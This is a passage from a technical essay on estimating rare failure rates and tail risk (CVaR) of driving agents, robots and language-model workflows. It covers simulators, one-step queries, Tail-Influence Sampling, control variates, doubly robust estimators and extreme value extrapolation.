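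For rare failures, it is better to use the simulator to find starting conditions that might lead to failure, then test them in real runs. Suppose that a policy has p = 0.0001, that whether it fails depends only on the starting condition, and that the simulator makes errors at the rates in DreamTrue's test. About 11.5% of simulated runs would end in failure, nearly all of them false alarms. Real runs from those starts would fail about once in 1,250, compared with once in 10,000 for ordinary starts. So although the simulator would overestimate p more than a thousandfold, it would cut the number of real runs needed to find a failure by a factor of eight.

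The team can also reweight the outcomes of these real runs to estimate p, as with any other failure predictor. It should include some ordinary starts, because only those can reveal failures that the simulator predicts as successes. How often the simulator makes that mistake depends largely on which failures were in its training data.

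## Which data make a fitted model accurate in the tail?

Some testers can choose those data. If a simulator can restart from any state, the tester can pick a state, run the policy for one step, and record the reward and the next state. Some language-model workflows also allow this, because the tester can write the prompt for a review step without running the steps that normally lead to it. We call each such one-step sample a query. After enough queries, the tester has a table of what tends to follow each state, and can compute the distribution of returns from it without completing a run.

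Suppose that our driving agent merges too close to another car in 1% of runs, and that it crashes from this position 1% of the time, so p = 0.0001. Estimating p with a relative standard error of 10% takes a million complete runs, because only one in a hundred reaches the dangerous position. With resets, the tester can query the merge and the dangerous position separately and multiply the two estimated probabilities. If each gets n queries, each estimate has a squared relative error of 99/n, and their product has one of about 198/n. The tester therefore needs 19,800 queries of each, or about 40,000 in total. Fewer queries are enough because, as in splitting, two larger probabilities replace one small one. If the crash instead happened in a single step with probability 0.0001, the tester would still need a million queries of that step.

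### Computing returns from single steps

Let G_h(s) be the return from state s with h steps left. With no steps left it is 0. Otherwise

G_h(s) = R + G_(h−1)(S′),

where R is the reward for the next step and S′ is the state that follows, both of them random. To get the distribution of G_h(s), we take the distribution of returns from each possible next state, shift it by the reward, and weight it by the probability of that step. Researchers call this rule the distributional Bellman equation. The tester applies it with one step left, then with two, and so on up to the full length of a run, and reads CVaR off the final distribution.

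The probabilities of R and S′ for a given state and action form a *kernel*. If a kernel stays the same throughout a run, the tester has to learn it only once, even if the run uses it many times. Bourigault and colleagues measured the benefit in workflows where a language model answers an exam question and then reviews its own answer. With four or six calls per run, learning a separate kernel for each stage gave 4 to 10 times the mean squared error of learning one shared kernel from the same total number of queries.

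The number of possible returns grows quickly with the length of a run, so the calculation usually stores probabilities only on a fixed grid. When a return falls between two grid points, its probability is split between them according to how close each one is. This preserves the mean but spreads the returns out. For example, suppose a run has two steps and each gives a reward of 0.5, so the return is always 1. On a grid of 0, 1 and 2, the first reward becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability. After the second step, the return is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The mean is still 1, but the CVaR at 10% has fallen from 1 to 0.

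This error is a bias, and Bourigault and colleagues prove that it is at most H × Δ, where H is the number of steps and Δ is the largest gap in the grid. Spreading returns out can't raise CVaR, so the grid can only make the policy look riskier than it is. The bias disappears if the grid includes every total that a partial run can reach. In the exam workflows, grids with only the totals of complete runs changed CVaR by a median of 0.02, and by more than 0.35 in about a tenth of cases.

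### Which kernels affect CVaR?

Tail-Influence Sampling, the method of Bourigault and colleagues, decides how many queries each kernel should get. It uses the formula CVaR = q − E[max(q − G, 0)] / alpha, and works out how far a single query can move the result:

1. From the observed reward and next state, compute the average shortfall below q that should follow, using the fitted model.
2. Subtract the kernel's average shortfall, which leaves the part due to chance in this one draw.
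3. Multiply by the weight that the kernel has at each stage of the calculation, and add up the stages.
4. Divide by −alpha.

A kernel's influence, σ, is the standard deviation of this number over the kernel's possible draws. It is high when the draws vary in ways that change how bad the worst runs are.

Neither the number of visits nor the variability of the rewards is a reliable substitute for influence. For example, suppose a one-step run uses one of ten kernels, chosen at random. The first returns 0 with probability 0.1 and 5/9 otherwise. The other nine return 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. All ten have the same mean, variance and number of visits. With an alpha of 10%, however, the cutoff q is 1/3, and only the first kernel ever returns less than that, so it has all the influence. Giving it nearly all the queries reduces the leading error to a tenth of what it is with an even split.

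If kernel g gets n_g queries, the mean squared error of the estimated CVaR is approximately

Σ σ_g² / n_g.

This approximation ignores terms that shrink faster as queries accumulate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is smallest when each kernel's share of the queries is proportional to its influence. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. With N queries in total, the error is then (Σ σ_g)² / N.

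For two kernels with influences of 1 and 3, the best shares are a quarter and three quarters:

| Share for influence 1 | Share for influence 3 | Mean squared error × N |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20 |
| 25% | 75% | 16 |
| 10% | 90% | 20 |
| 75% | 25% | 37 |
| 99% | 1% | 901 |

The best split of 1,000 queries is as accurate as an even split of 1,250, a modest saving. But giving the more influential kernel almost no queries multiplies the error by more than 50.

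### The pilot and the anchor

The tester doesn't know the influences in advance, so the method uses part of the query budget for a pilot. It queries every kernel equally often, fits a provisional model and estimates the influences. It then divides the main queries according to the estimated shares, except for a small portion that it spreads evenly, and uses only the main queries in the final estimate. Bourigault and colleagues prove that as the budget grows, the error approaches that of the best split, even counting the queries used in the pilot. A pilot of about N^(2/3) queries in total is enough.

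With a limited budget, the pilot may use more queries than it saves. In the two-kernel example, the best split is only 1.25 times as efficient as an even one, so a pilot that uses 20% of the budget cancels the gain even if its estimates are perfect. In a test with ten equally influential kernels and 400 queries for each, the method had 4.3 times the error of an even split.

Statisticians have found the same problem in experiments on people. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that Neyman allocation can do worse than equal groups when the pilot is small, especially if outcomes vary by similar amounts in each group or include rare extremes. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) attributes this to treating the pilot's estimates as exact. A group whose few pilot outcomes happen to be similar then gets almost no further observations.

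To guard against this, Bourigault and colleagues average the influence-based shares with shares based on how often runs visit each kernel, a defensive mixture they call an anchor. Every kernel keeps at least half of its influence-based share, so its term in the error formula at most doubles. In the limit of a large budget, the anchored version therefore has at most twice the best possible error. If the pilot gives our two kernels 99% and 1% but runs visit them equally often, the anchor changes the shares to 74.5% and 25.5%, and the error constant falls from 901 to 37. If the pilot is right, the anchor raises the constant only from 16 to 17.

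In the exam workflows with six calls per run, the version without an anchor had 1.4 and 1.8 times the error of an even split for two of the six language models. The anchor reduced both ratios to about 0.06.

### Results on a cliff and on financial reports

CliffWalking is a standard test in which an agent crosses a small grid beside a cliff. In the slippery version, each move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time, and otherwise sideways. A fall costs 100 points and sends the agent back to the start. Bourigault and colleagues estimated the CVaR of a fixed policy over 20 steps, with an alpha of 10%. There were 149 kernels and a budget of 400 queries for each, which would also pay for 2,980 complete runs:

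| How the budget was spent | Mean squared error × 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Tail-Influence Sampling | 1.9 |
| Shares based on influence on the mean | 2.3 |
| Shares based on visits (learned occupancy) | 3.2 |
| Complete runs | 8.0 |
| Even split | 217 |

The error was 41% lower than with visit-based shares and 76% lower than with complete runs. Complete runs needed two to three times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. The even split did badly because it used most of its queries on squares the agent hardly ever reaches.

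In the financial workflows, the language model chose one of eight candidate answers to a question about a company's report, then reviewed its choice. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the anchored method had 2.4 to 3.4 times lower mean squared error than complete runs, depending on the review instructions, with six calls per run and 400 queries per kernel. For Qwen3-4B, which rarely changed its answers, complete runs had about half the error of the anchored method. Its pilots seldom contained a mistake, so they provided little data for estimating influence.

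Both experiments replayed recorded probabilities instead of making new model calls. This was practical because each response was only two tokens, a choice and a confidence level. Each question has 73 kernels, so a live test of this size would take 29,200 calls per question.

### When the best data for CVaR are the best data for the mean

The gain on financial questions didn't come from the tail-based score. When Bourigault and colleagues replaced it with a score for influence on the mean return and kept the rest of the anchored method, the error was clearly lower in 15 of 16 comparisons with three-call reviews and in 9 of 12 with six-call reviews.

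When returns below the best possible one have a probability less than alpha, CVaR is the mean shifted and rescaled. Bourigault and colleagues prove that each kernel's influence on CVaR is then its influence on the mean divided by alpha, so the best shares are the same for both. The mean-based score is also easier to learn, because it doesn't depend on the cutoff q.

This applies to any policy with yes-or-no failures and a p below alpha, including our driving agent with an alpha of 10%. If a run visits a state at most once, that state's influence on p is the probability of reaching it multiplied by the standard deviation, after the next step, of the failure probability V. A run always reaches the merge, after which V is 0.01 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so the influence is 1 × 0.000995. A run reaches the dangerous position with probability 0.01, after which V is 1 with probability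 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so the influence is 0.01 × 0.0995, the same as for the merge. The tester should therefore split the queries evenly between the two states, as we did above. Splitting them in proportion to visits, 100 to 1, would take about a million queries, no fewer than the number of complete runs needed.

A tail-based score helps when bad returns are common enough to fill the worst alpha fraction of runs and differ in severity. In exam workflows with a score that made confident mistakes almost worthless, the tail-based anchor had clearly lower error than the mean-based anchor in 23 of 24 comparisons. The pilot provides both sets of shares, so it can help choose between the two versions. A rule that used the tail-based score only when the two sets differed enough picked the better version, or an equally good one, in 141 of 148 cases. Four of the seven mistakes came from Qwen3-4B on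 financial questions, where failures were too rare for the pilot to measure the difference.

### How many queries are enough for any policy?

Reinforcement-learning theorists call the ability to query any state a "generative model", a term unrelated to models that generate text or images. They usually study endless runs in which a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as an immediate one, so 1/(1 − γ) is effectively the length of a run. They typically ask how many queries per state guarantee a given accuracy in the worst case.

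Rowland, Wenliang and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, answer it for the whole return distribution. Apart from logarithmic factors, about

1 / (ε² × (1 − γ)³)

queries per state are enough, where ε is the permitted Wasserstein-1 distance, the area between the true and estimated cumulative distribution curves. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier proved a bound larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The new bound matches the minimum for estimating the mean return alone, so by this measure the whole distribution takes essentially no more data than its average. A finer grid takes more computing but no more queries.

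The tail still takes many queries to estimate. An error of ε in the area can become an error of ε/alpha in CVaR, because it may all lie in the worst alpha of runs. With an alpha of 0.1%, keeping the same guarantee for CVaR would take a million times as many queries. That figure is probably too pessimistic. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) gives an extra factor of 1/alpha for ordinary CVaR, a thousand in this case, which is the same as for direct testing.

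The choice of distance matters for the same reason. *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) represents the distribution by m equally likely returns instead of a fixed grid. If extreme rewards are rare, increasing m doesn't worsen the error rate for Wasserstein distances of order 1 or 2, which average over the distribution. For a higher order k, which gives more weight to the largest errors, the error can grow as m^(1/2 − 1/k). With k = 4, making m 10,000 times larger can make the error ten times larger.

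Resets are valuable because ordinary runs rarely visit dangerous states. *Statistical Efficiency of Distributional Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) gives a lower bound on the data needed when they arrive as one continuous sequence of steps. The bound includes an extra factor of 1/μ, where μ is the share of steps spent in the rarest state. If that share is one step in 10,000, the factor is 10,000. With resets, the amount of data needed grows with the number of states instead.

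### Missed outcomes and missing information

The guarantees for Tail-Influence Sampling apply when the list of states is finite and that list, the length of a run, the grid and alpha stay fixed as the number of queries grows. Bourigault and colleagues note that the result isn't uniform over increasingly rare events, so a tester can't use it to work out how many queries a one-in-a-million failure needs. They also give no guarantee for the error at any particular number of queries.

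A pilot can easily miss the outcome that matters. On CliffWalking it used 41 queries per kernel. The same number of queries at our driving agent's dangerous position would include no crash 66% of the time, and the position would then look harmless in the fitted model. If the agent also had a more common type of failure elsewhere, most of the main queries would go there. The anchor would help little, because runs rarely visit the dangerous position. It worked in the language-model workflows partly because the less visited half of the kernels had almost no influence on the tail. With an added calculator that was wrong 1% of the time, the states with a wrong result received 0.7% of Qwen3-4B's visits but had 5.8% of the tail influence.

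Many policies have too many states to query one by one. A language-model agent's state, for example, includes the whole conversation and the files it has changed. Jin, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Distributional Temporal Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, replace the table with a linear function of a state's features, and again find that the full distribution is no harder to learn than the mean. But the tester still has to choose features that contain the relevant information. In the review workflows, the prompts left out earlier answers, so the next response could depend only on the current answer and confidence level.

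If a state leaves out something that matters, the model's error becomes bias again. Suppose that only 10% of the driving agent's runs are on wet roads, but half of its dangerous merges happen there. From the dangerous position it crashes with probability 0.019 in the wet and 0.001 in the dry, which averages 0.01 over the dangerous merges, so p is still 0.0001. Now suppose that the tester's states record positions and speeds but not the weather, and that each reset draws the weather afresh. Queries from the dangerous position are then wet only 10% of the time, and the crash rate is

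0.1 × 0.019 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0028.

The model multiplies this by 0.01 and estimates p as 0.000028, less than a third of the true value. Extra queries cannot correct this estimate, because only complete runs keep the same weather from the merge to the crash.

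## Can a few real runs remove a model's bias?

Complete real runs can correct a model like this even if nobody knows what it leaves out. The tester compares real and simulated outcomes from the same starts and adds the average gap to the model's estimate. For the model without the weather, the average gap is only 0.000072, so measuring it takes many real runs.

### The difference estimator

Let Y_i be 1 if real run i fails and 0 otherwise, and let S_i be the simulated outcome from the same start. Besides these n pairs, the tester makes N further simulated runs with outcomes S′_j, where N is usually much larger than n. The difference estimator is

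(1/N) Σ S′_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − S_i).

The expected value of the first average is p_sim, the simulator's failure rate, and that of the second is p − p_sim. These expected values add up to p, so the estimator is unbiased however bad the simulator is.

The proof requires both sets of starts to come from the deployment distribution, because otherwise the two values of p_sim differ and don't cancel. It also requires that the real runs play no part in fitting the simulator. A simulator that had memorised them would reproduce every outcome, so the measured gap would be zero even if the simulator was wrong everywhere else.

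To find the variance, let m be the share of real failures that the simulator misses, and let its false alarms be f times as common as real failures. Then Y − S is 1 with probability m × p, −1 with probability f × p, and 0 otherwise. Its average square is (m + f)p, and the square of its average is negligible, so the variance of the estimate is about

(m + f)p/n + p_sim/N.

Enough simulated runs make the second term negligible. Plain Monte Carlo has a variance of p/n, so the correction multiplies the number of real runs needed for the same precision by m + f. If p = 0.0001 and m and f are both 0.1, a relative standard error of 10% takes 200,000 real runs instead of a million.

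### A correction that depends on four runs

Those 200,000 pairs should contain about 20 real failures. The simulator reproduces 18 of them, misses two and adds two false alarms, so the correction depends entirely on about four runs. Estimating the gap is therefore also a rare-event problem, and disagreements between the simulator and reality become rarer as the simulator improves. If m and f are both 0.01, the formula requires only 20,000 pairs, but 96% of tests that size contain no disagreements. A simulator that misses half of the failures and has no false alarms would also show no disagreements in 37% of these tests, so the test often can't distinguish the two simulators.

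With few real runs, the correction can increase the error. Without correction, the simulator that misses half of the failures has a relative error of 50%. Correcting it with 10,000 pairs raises the root-mean-square error to 71%. In 61% of these tests, the pairs include no missed failure, so the estimate stays at 0.00005. A single missed failure raises it to 0.00015. The corrected estimate is more accurate than the uncorrected one only with more than 20,000 pairs.

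### How much weight should the simulator get?

False alarms can do more damage than missed failures, because their number has no upper limit. *Control variates*, an older and more general method, protect against this by giving the simulator an adjustable weight β:

(average of Y) + β × (average of S′ − average of S).

With β = 0 this is plain Monte Carlo, and with β = 1 it is the difference estimator. The bracket averages to zero, so any β chosen in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the best β and show that it reduces the variance to

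(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes of the same run. The tester has to estimate β and ρ from the pairs, and using the same pairs for the final estimate adds a small bias.

For rare failures, the best β is roughly the share of simulated failures that also happen in reality. Multiplying it by the share of real failures that the simulator reproduces gives ρ². The table shows the number of real runs needed for a relative standard error of 10% when p = 0.0001 and simulated runs are unlimited:

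| Simulator | Difference estimator | Best β |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% of failures, as many false alarms | 200,000 | 190,000 |
| Misses half, no false alarms | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Error rates of DreamTrue, the robot world model | about 1 billion | about 1 million |
| Perfect, but with its own random events | about 2 million | about 1 million |

Plain Monte Carlo needs a million runs. Because of DreamTrue's false alarms, the difference estimator would need a thousand times as many. The best β gives almost no weight to the simulator and saves less than 0.1% of the million runs.

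The last row assumes a simulator that has exactly the right probabilities but draws its own gusts and traffic. Our driving agent fails from a hard start only 0.9% of the time, so when a real run fails, the simulated run from the same start almost always succeeds, and when a simulated run fails, the real one almost always succeeds. Such a simulator gives a perfect plug-in estimate but is useless for correction. Repeating each simulated run many times to get the exact failure probability f(x) for each start would save only 0.8% of the real runs, whereas using f(x) to choose the starts saves five sixths of them. For a correction to save many runs, the simulator has to reproduce the chance events of each real run, or the start alone has to determine the outcome.

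### Results for driving and walking robots

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested control variates on real driving. Their simulator reconstructed recorded scenes, so it could reproduce much of what had happened on each drive. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, the real and simulated values had a correlation of 0.995. With 138 pairs of real and simulated runs and 781 further simulated runs, the estimate was as precise as one from 807 real runs. The further runs made up only 85% of all simulated runs (N/(N + n) = 0.85), so even a perfect correlation could not have reduced the variance by more than 85%.

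On a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and using the simulator reduced the variance of the estimate by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 50 of the 200 pairs of simulated and real runs to train a function that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but left only 150 pairs for the estimate, so the variance was 6% lower than with all 200 real runs and no simulator.

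These experiments estimated averages of graded scores, and a high correlation for scores may not mean a high correlation for failures. If a simulator places all other cars 20 centimetres too far away, its distances correlate perfectly with the real ones, but it shows a light collision as a near miss. Luo and colleagues also used a simple simulation as a stand-in for a more realistic one, and the two had a correlation of about 0.43 for whether a car came within a second of a collision. Since ρ² is 0.18, control variates would save at most 18% of the runs. They leave CVaR and other tail measures to future work.

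### Several models with different costs

Engineers call the general approach *multi-fidelity estimation*. It combines one trusted source with several less accurate ones that take less time or money, such as a real robot, a physics simulator and a world model. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, give the estimator as

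(average of Y) + Σ β_k × (average of model k over N_k runs − its average over N_(k−1) runs),

where N_0 is the number of real runs and each less expensive model gets at least as many runs as the one before. Every bracket averages to zero, so errors in the models don't bias the estimate. The models don't have to be accurate as long as their outputs rise and fall with the real ones.

To divide the budget, the tester must know what each run costs and how strongly the models are correlated. With one simulator and β = 1, the best number of simulated runs per real run is

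sqrt(Var(S)/Var(Y − S) × cost of a real run/cost of a simulated run).

If m and f are both 0.1 and a real run costs 10,000 times as much as a simulated one, the best number is about 224, and the total cost falls by a factor of 4.8 compared with plain Monte Carlo. If a real run costs only 100 times as much, the best number is 22 and the total cost falls by a factor of 3.3. For a very safe policy, though, the tester won't know m and f in advance, because a small pilot contains no failures.

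### Choosing which starts to pair

Since disagreements are rare, the tester can look for them with importance sampling. Suppose that our driving agent's 1% of hard starts also cause 90% of the disagreements. Running 23% of the pairs from those starts and reweighting the differences reduces the 200,000 pairs to about 34,000. Renganathan and Booth use this combination to correct their surrogate with weighted real outcomes. As usual with importance sampling, the proposal may rarely sample some failures, in this case those that have never occurred in the simulator.

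*Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) builds control variates from the proposals. If a tester draws runs from a mixture of several proposals, the ratio of one proposal's probability to the mixture's probability has an average of exactly 1. Subtracting any fixed multiple of (ratio − 1) from each weighted outcome therefore adds no bias. With the best multiples, a half-and-half mixture of two proposals never needs more than twice as many runs as the better proposal alone, however bad the other is.

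A ten-second scene with ten possible proposals at each tenth of a second would have 10^102 such ratios, so the method uses only the few moments when another car's behaviour is critical. In simulated overtaking, it needed about a tenth as many tests as importance sampling alone. The testers must know the probabilities of the other cars' actions, which are available in a simulator but not on a public road.

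### Correcting a model with another policy's runs

Sometimes the real runs come from an older policy. Importance sampling can reweight them, and a fitted model can predict what the new policy would do. The *doubly robust* estimator of Jiang and Li combines the two. For a single decision, each recorded run contributes

V̂(s) + w × (Y − Q̂(s, a)),

where s is the state, a is the action the old policy took, and w is the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's. Q̂ is the model's predicted probability of failure after that action, and V̂ is the average of Q̂ over the new policy's actions. Averaged over the old policy's actions, w × Q̂ equals V̂, so the model's predictions cancel and the average of w × Y remains, which is the new policy's p. For longer runs, the same formula applies at every step, working back from the last. The model's predictions take the place of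 paired simulated runs, but its training data must be separate from the runs in the formula.

The tester must also know the old policy's action probabilities. Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation*, show that if these probabilities are only estimates, the bias depends on the product of the error in the weights and the error in the model's predictions. For a single decision, weights that are 10% too low and predictions that are 50% too low make the estimate only 5% too low. If either the weights or the predictions are exactly right, the bias is zero, which is why the method is called "doubly robust". Farajtabar and colleagues also train the model to minimise the variance of the final estimate instead of the model's prediction error, so the model is most accurate where its errors would affect the estimate most.

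How much this correction helps with rare failures depends on where the randomness comes from. Jiang and Li point out that the correction reduces only the variance due to the policy's choice of actions, so the variance can stay high even with a perfect Q̂. If a gust of wind decides whether the car crashes, we still need enough runs to include such gusts. For a language model that answers a fixed prompt without tools, however, all the randomness is in its choice of tokens, so a perfect Q̂ would remove the variance completely. In practice Q̂ is imperfect, and its errors are multiplied by weights that can grow very large over a long answer.

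### From the mean to CVaR

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, extend this from the average return to the whole distribution. They first estimate F(t), the probability that the new policy's return G is at most t, for every t:

F̂(t) = (1/n) Σ w_i × [1 if G_i ≤ t, otherwise 0],

where w_i is the weight of the whole run. This is unbiased, but large weights can push it above 1, so they cap it there, which introduces a bias that disappears as n grows. Their doubly robust version adds a model's predicted distribution and corrects it with the weighted runs. It has a much lower variance, and when the model is right it reaches the Cramér–Rao bound, the lowest variance that an unbiased estimator can have.

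The tester can then calculate CVaR, the variance or other risk measures from the same curve, with guarantees that hold for all of them at once. For CVaR, the guarantee is weak. If F̂ is within ε of F everywhere and returns span a range D, the error in CVaR is at most D × ε/alpha. With returns between 0 and 1 and an alpha of 0.1%, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 requires an ε of 0.0001. Since ε shrinks with the square root of n, this takes roughly 100 million runs even if all the weights are 1. Direct testing needs at most about 100,000 runs for a standard error of 0.1. The guarantee requires so many runs because it covers the whole curve, while CVaR depends only on the lowest returns. Huang and colleagues note that the variance of F̂(t) can be small at low t, where F(t) is close to zero, so the actual error in CVaR may be well below the guarantee.

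### Prediction-powered inference for robots

*Prediction-powered inference* combines a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. To estimate an average, it uses the difference estimator and adds a confidence interval. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied it to robot arms that pick up objects. They scored each run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a grasp, and used photographs to build simulated copies of about 120 real objects.

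| Policy | Average real score | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of the differences | Real runs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to pick up a tomato | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| General-purpose, four positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| General-purpose, three easier positions | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

Each estimate used 60 pairs. The first row shows a saving of less than half of the runs, even though the differences have about half the variance of the real scores. This is partly because the researchers used intervals that are valid for any number of runs, and these are wider than the usual ones.

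The last row is the closest to a safe policy. The robot almost always succeeded, and the simulator didn't predict which of the few remaining runs would go badly. The differences between simulated and real scores varied twice as much as the real scores, as they would if simulated and real failures were unrelated. This is a single experiment with one policy, but any very safe policy poses the same problem, because the simulator has to predict which few runs will fail.

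The extra simulated runs may also have come from a slightly different distribution. For the general-purpose policy with four positions, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects but 0.772 on about 2,100 others from online collections. The correction therefore lowers the estimate from 0.825 to about 0.78. Some of the gap between the two simulated averages may be due to chance, but any part due to the choice of objects biases the corrected estimate.

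### When pairing fails

A tester can't always recreate a real run in a simulator. On a public road, nobody knows in advance what other drivers will do, so a simulator can replay a drive only after the car has completed it. If the real and simulated runs are unrelated, their correlation is zero, so the best β is also zero and the method reduces to plain Monte Carlo. Luo and colleagues suggest pairing each drive with the average simulated result for its category, such as night driving in a city. This can help with ordinary scores, but for rare failures the average is less informative than the exact value of f(x), which saved 0.8% of the runs.

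Pairing single steps is another option. To improve estimates of long-run return during training, *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) sets a simulator to a recorded state and action and compares the predicted next step with the real one. The method needs a simulator that can start from any recorded state. It also needs the ratio between how often each combination of state and action occurs in reality and how often it occurs in simulation, which is difficult to estimate for rare, dangerous states.

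Published correlations can make a simulator look more suitable for pairing than it is. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that the correlations reported for one world model compare average results across four policies and so don't measure agreement on individual runs. Two simulators with the same failure rate for every policy would agree perfectly by that measure, even if they never failed on the same run.

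With logged data, the worst case is an action the old policy never took. Suppose the new driving agent accelerates at one amber light in a thousand and crashes 10% of the time when it does, while the old agent always braked, so the log contains no accelerations. These crashes add 0.0001 to p for a run with one amber light. If the model predicts a crash probability of 1% instead of 10%, the doubly robust estimate includes only 0.00001 for this risk, and more logs from the old agent can't correct the error. Farajtabar and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the old policy sometimes takes every action the new one might. In practice, the log can still miss an action if the old policy takes it very rarely. If the old agent accelerated at one amber light in 100,000, a log of 10,000 lights would have a 90% chance of containing no accelerations.

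### Are the intervals valid with a handful of failures?

The usual confidence interval depends on how much the observed differences vary, so it is too narrow when the real and simulated results agree in every pair. With 20,000 pairs and the simulator that misses half of the failures, this happens 37% of the time. The interval then accounts for only the noise in the simulated runs. With enough simulated runs, it is a narrow range around 0.00005 that excludes the true failure rate of 0.0001.

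Badithela and colleagues saw a similar problem in tests with artificial data. As the number of simulated runs grew, the intervals of Luo and colleagues contained the true average less often than they should have. Those intervals use Chebyshev's inequality, which is valid if the variance is known, but here the variance was estimated from 100 pairs. Chebyshev intervals also become very wide at high confidence. Reducing the chance of error from 10% to 0.01% makes them about 32 times wider, while a Hoeffding interval becomes less than twice as wide. The intervals of Badithela and colleagues were valid in all the tests, as the theory guarantees for any score with known limits. However, the averages in the artificial data were close to 0.5, so the tests don't show how wide the intervals would be for rare failures.

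We can get a valid upper limit on the probability of a rare failure, p, by separately counting the failures that the simulator misses. The simulator either reproduces a real failure or misses it, so p can't exceed p_sim plus the probability of a missed failure. If 30,000 real runs contain no failures, the rule of three limits that probability to 0.0001, and the limit on p becomes p_sim + 0.0001. But the same runs already limit p to 0.0001 without the simulator, so using it doesn't lower the limit.

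Pairing real runs with simulated ones helps a little when there are more failures. Suppose that 200,000 pairs contain 20 real failures, of which the simulator missed two, and that a very large simulation gives a p_sim of 0.0001. The real runs alone give a 95% upper limit of 0.000145 on p. The two missed failures give an upper limit of 0.000031 on the probability of a miss, and adding this to p_sim lowers the limit on p to 0.000131.

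## Can the tail be extrapolated from runs that did not fail?

Pairing lowers the limit only once some real runs have failed, and a very safe policy may not fail in any feasible test. Extrapolation needs no failures. The tester scores how close each run came to failing, fits a curve to the highest scores and extends it to the point of failure. Unlike importance sampling, this method does not provoke failures on purpose. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) warn in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that provoking severe failures can be dangerous even during a test.

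### From a yes-or-no signal to a score

For our driving agent, the score could rise as the gap to the nearest car shrinks. A single answer from a language model is usually either harmful or harmless, but the chance that a prompt leads to a harmful answer, which we have called f(x), can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If one prompt draws a harmful answer once in a hundred tries and another once in a million, a single answer from each will probably be harmless, but f is ten thousand times higher for the first prompt.

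Extrapolation requires a score that rises as inputs get closer to causing failure. For the brittle agent from the first section, f is zero on all but one prompt in a million, so almost any test would return only zeros and leave us nothing to extrapolate. Extrapolation suits policies whose dangerous inputs are extreme versions of slightly dangerous ones.

### The shape of a tail

Extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values, gives a reason to expect certain curves. For a wide class of distributions, the amount y by which scores exceed a threshold u approaches a *generalized Pareto distribution* as u rises:

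P(score > u + y, given score > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ).

Here β sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law, and very high scores are relatively common. If ξ is negative, the scores have an upper limit. At ξ = 0, called the Gumbel case, the formula becomes e^(−y/β). This exponential tail is a straight line when we plot the logarithm of the share of runs above each score. The theorem doesn't give the value of ξ or how high the threshold must be.

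Suppose one run in a hundred scores above 2 and one in a thousand scores above 3. If the tail is exponential, each extra point makes a score ten times rarer, so one run in a million should score above 6. But curves with other shapes pass through the same two points:

| ξ | Score that one run in a million exceeds | Probability of a score above 6 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.000001 |
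| 0.2 | 11.1 | 0.000024 |

A test of 10,000 runs would contain about 100 scores above 2. The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ from 100 scores has a standard error of about 0.1, so the data could barely rule out the top and bottom rows. If a score above 6 means a crash, the tester can't tell a policy that never crashes from one that crashes 24 times in a million runs. This result is still more informative than the rule of three, which only shows that p is below 0.0003.

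Extrapolating with any of the three curves means assuming that the most dangerous runs are more extreme versions of the others. Now suppose that one input in 100,000 is of a different kind and scores 8. A test of 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no such input, in which case its scores look exactly as before. Under the exponential curve, a score of 8 has a probability of one in 100 million, which is a thousand times too low. In a deployment of a million runs, the forecast for the worst score is 6, but about ten runs will score 8. The theorem still holds above a high enough threshold, but here only the unusual inputs would exceed it, and the test contains none of them.

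### Where does the tail begin?

Choosing a threshold means balancing bias against variance. With a low threshold, the tester has many scores to fit, so the random error is small. But most of those scores come from ordinary runs, whose distribution may have a different shape from the far tail.

For example, suppose the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a run fails if its score is above 4.75, which has a probability of one in a million. If we draw a straight line through the scores that one run in ten and one run in a hundred exceed, the estimate of p is nearly 50 times too high. If we draw it through the scores that one run in a hundred and one run in a thousand exceed, the estimate is nearly seven times too high. But in a test of 10,000 runs, only ten scores lie beyond the upper point of the second line, compared with 100 for the first, so the second estimate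 has a larger random error.

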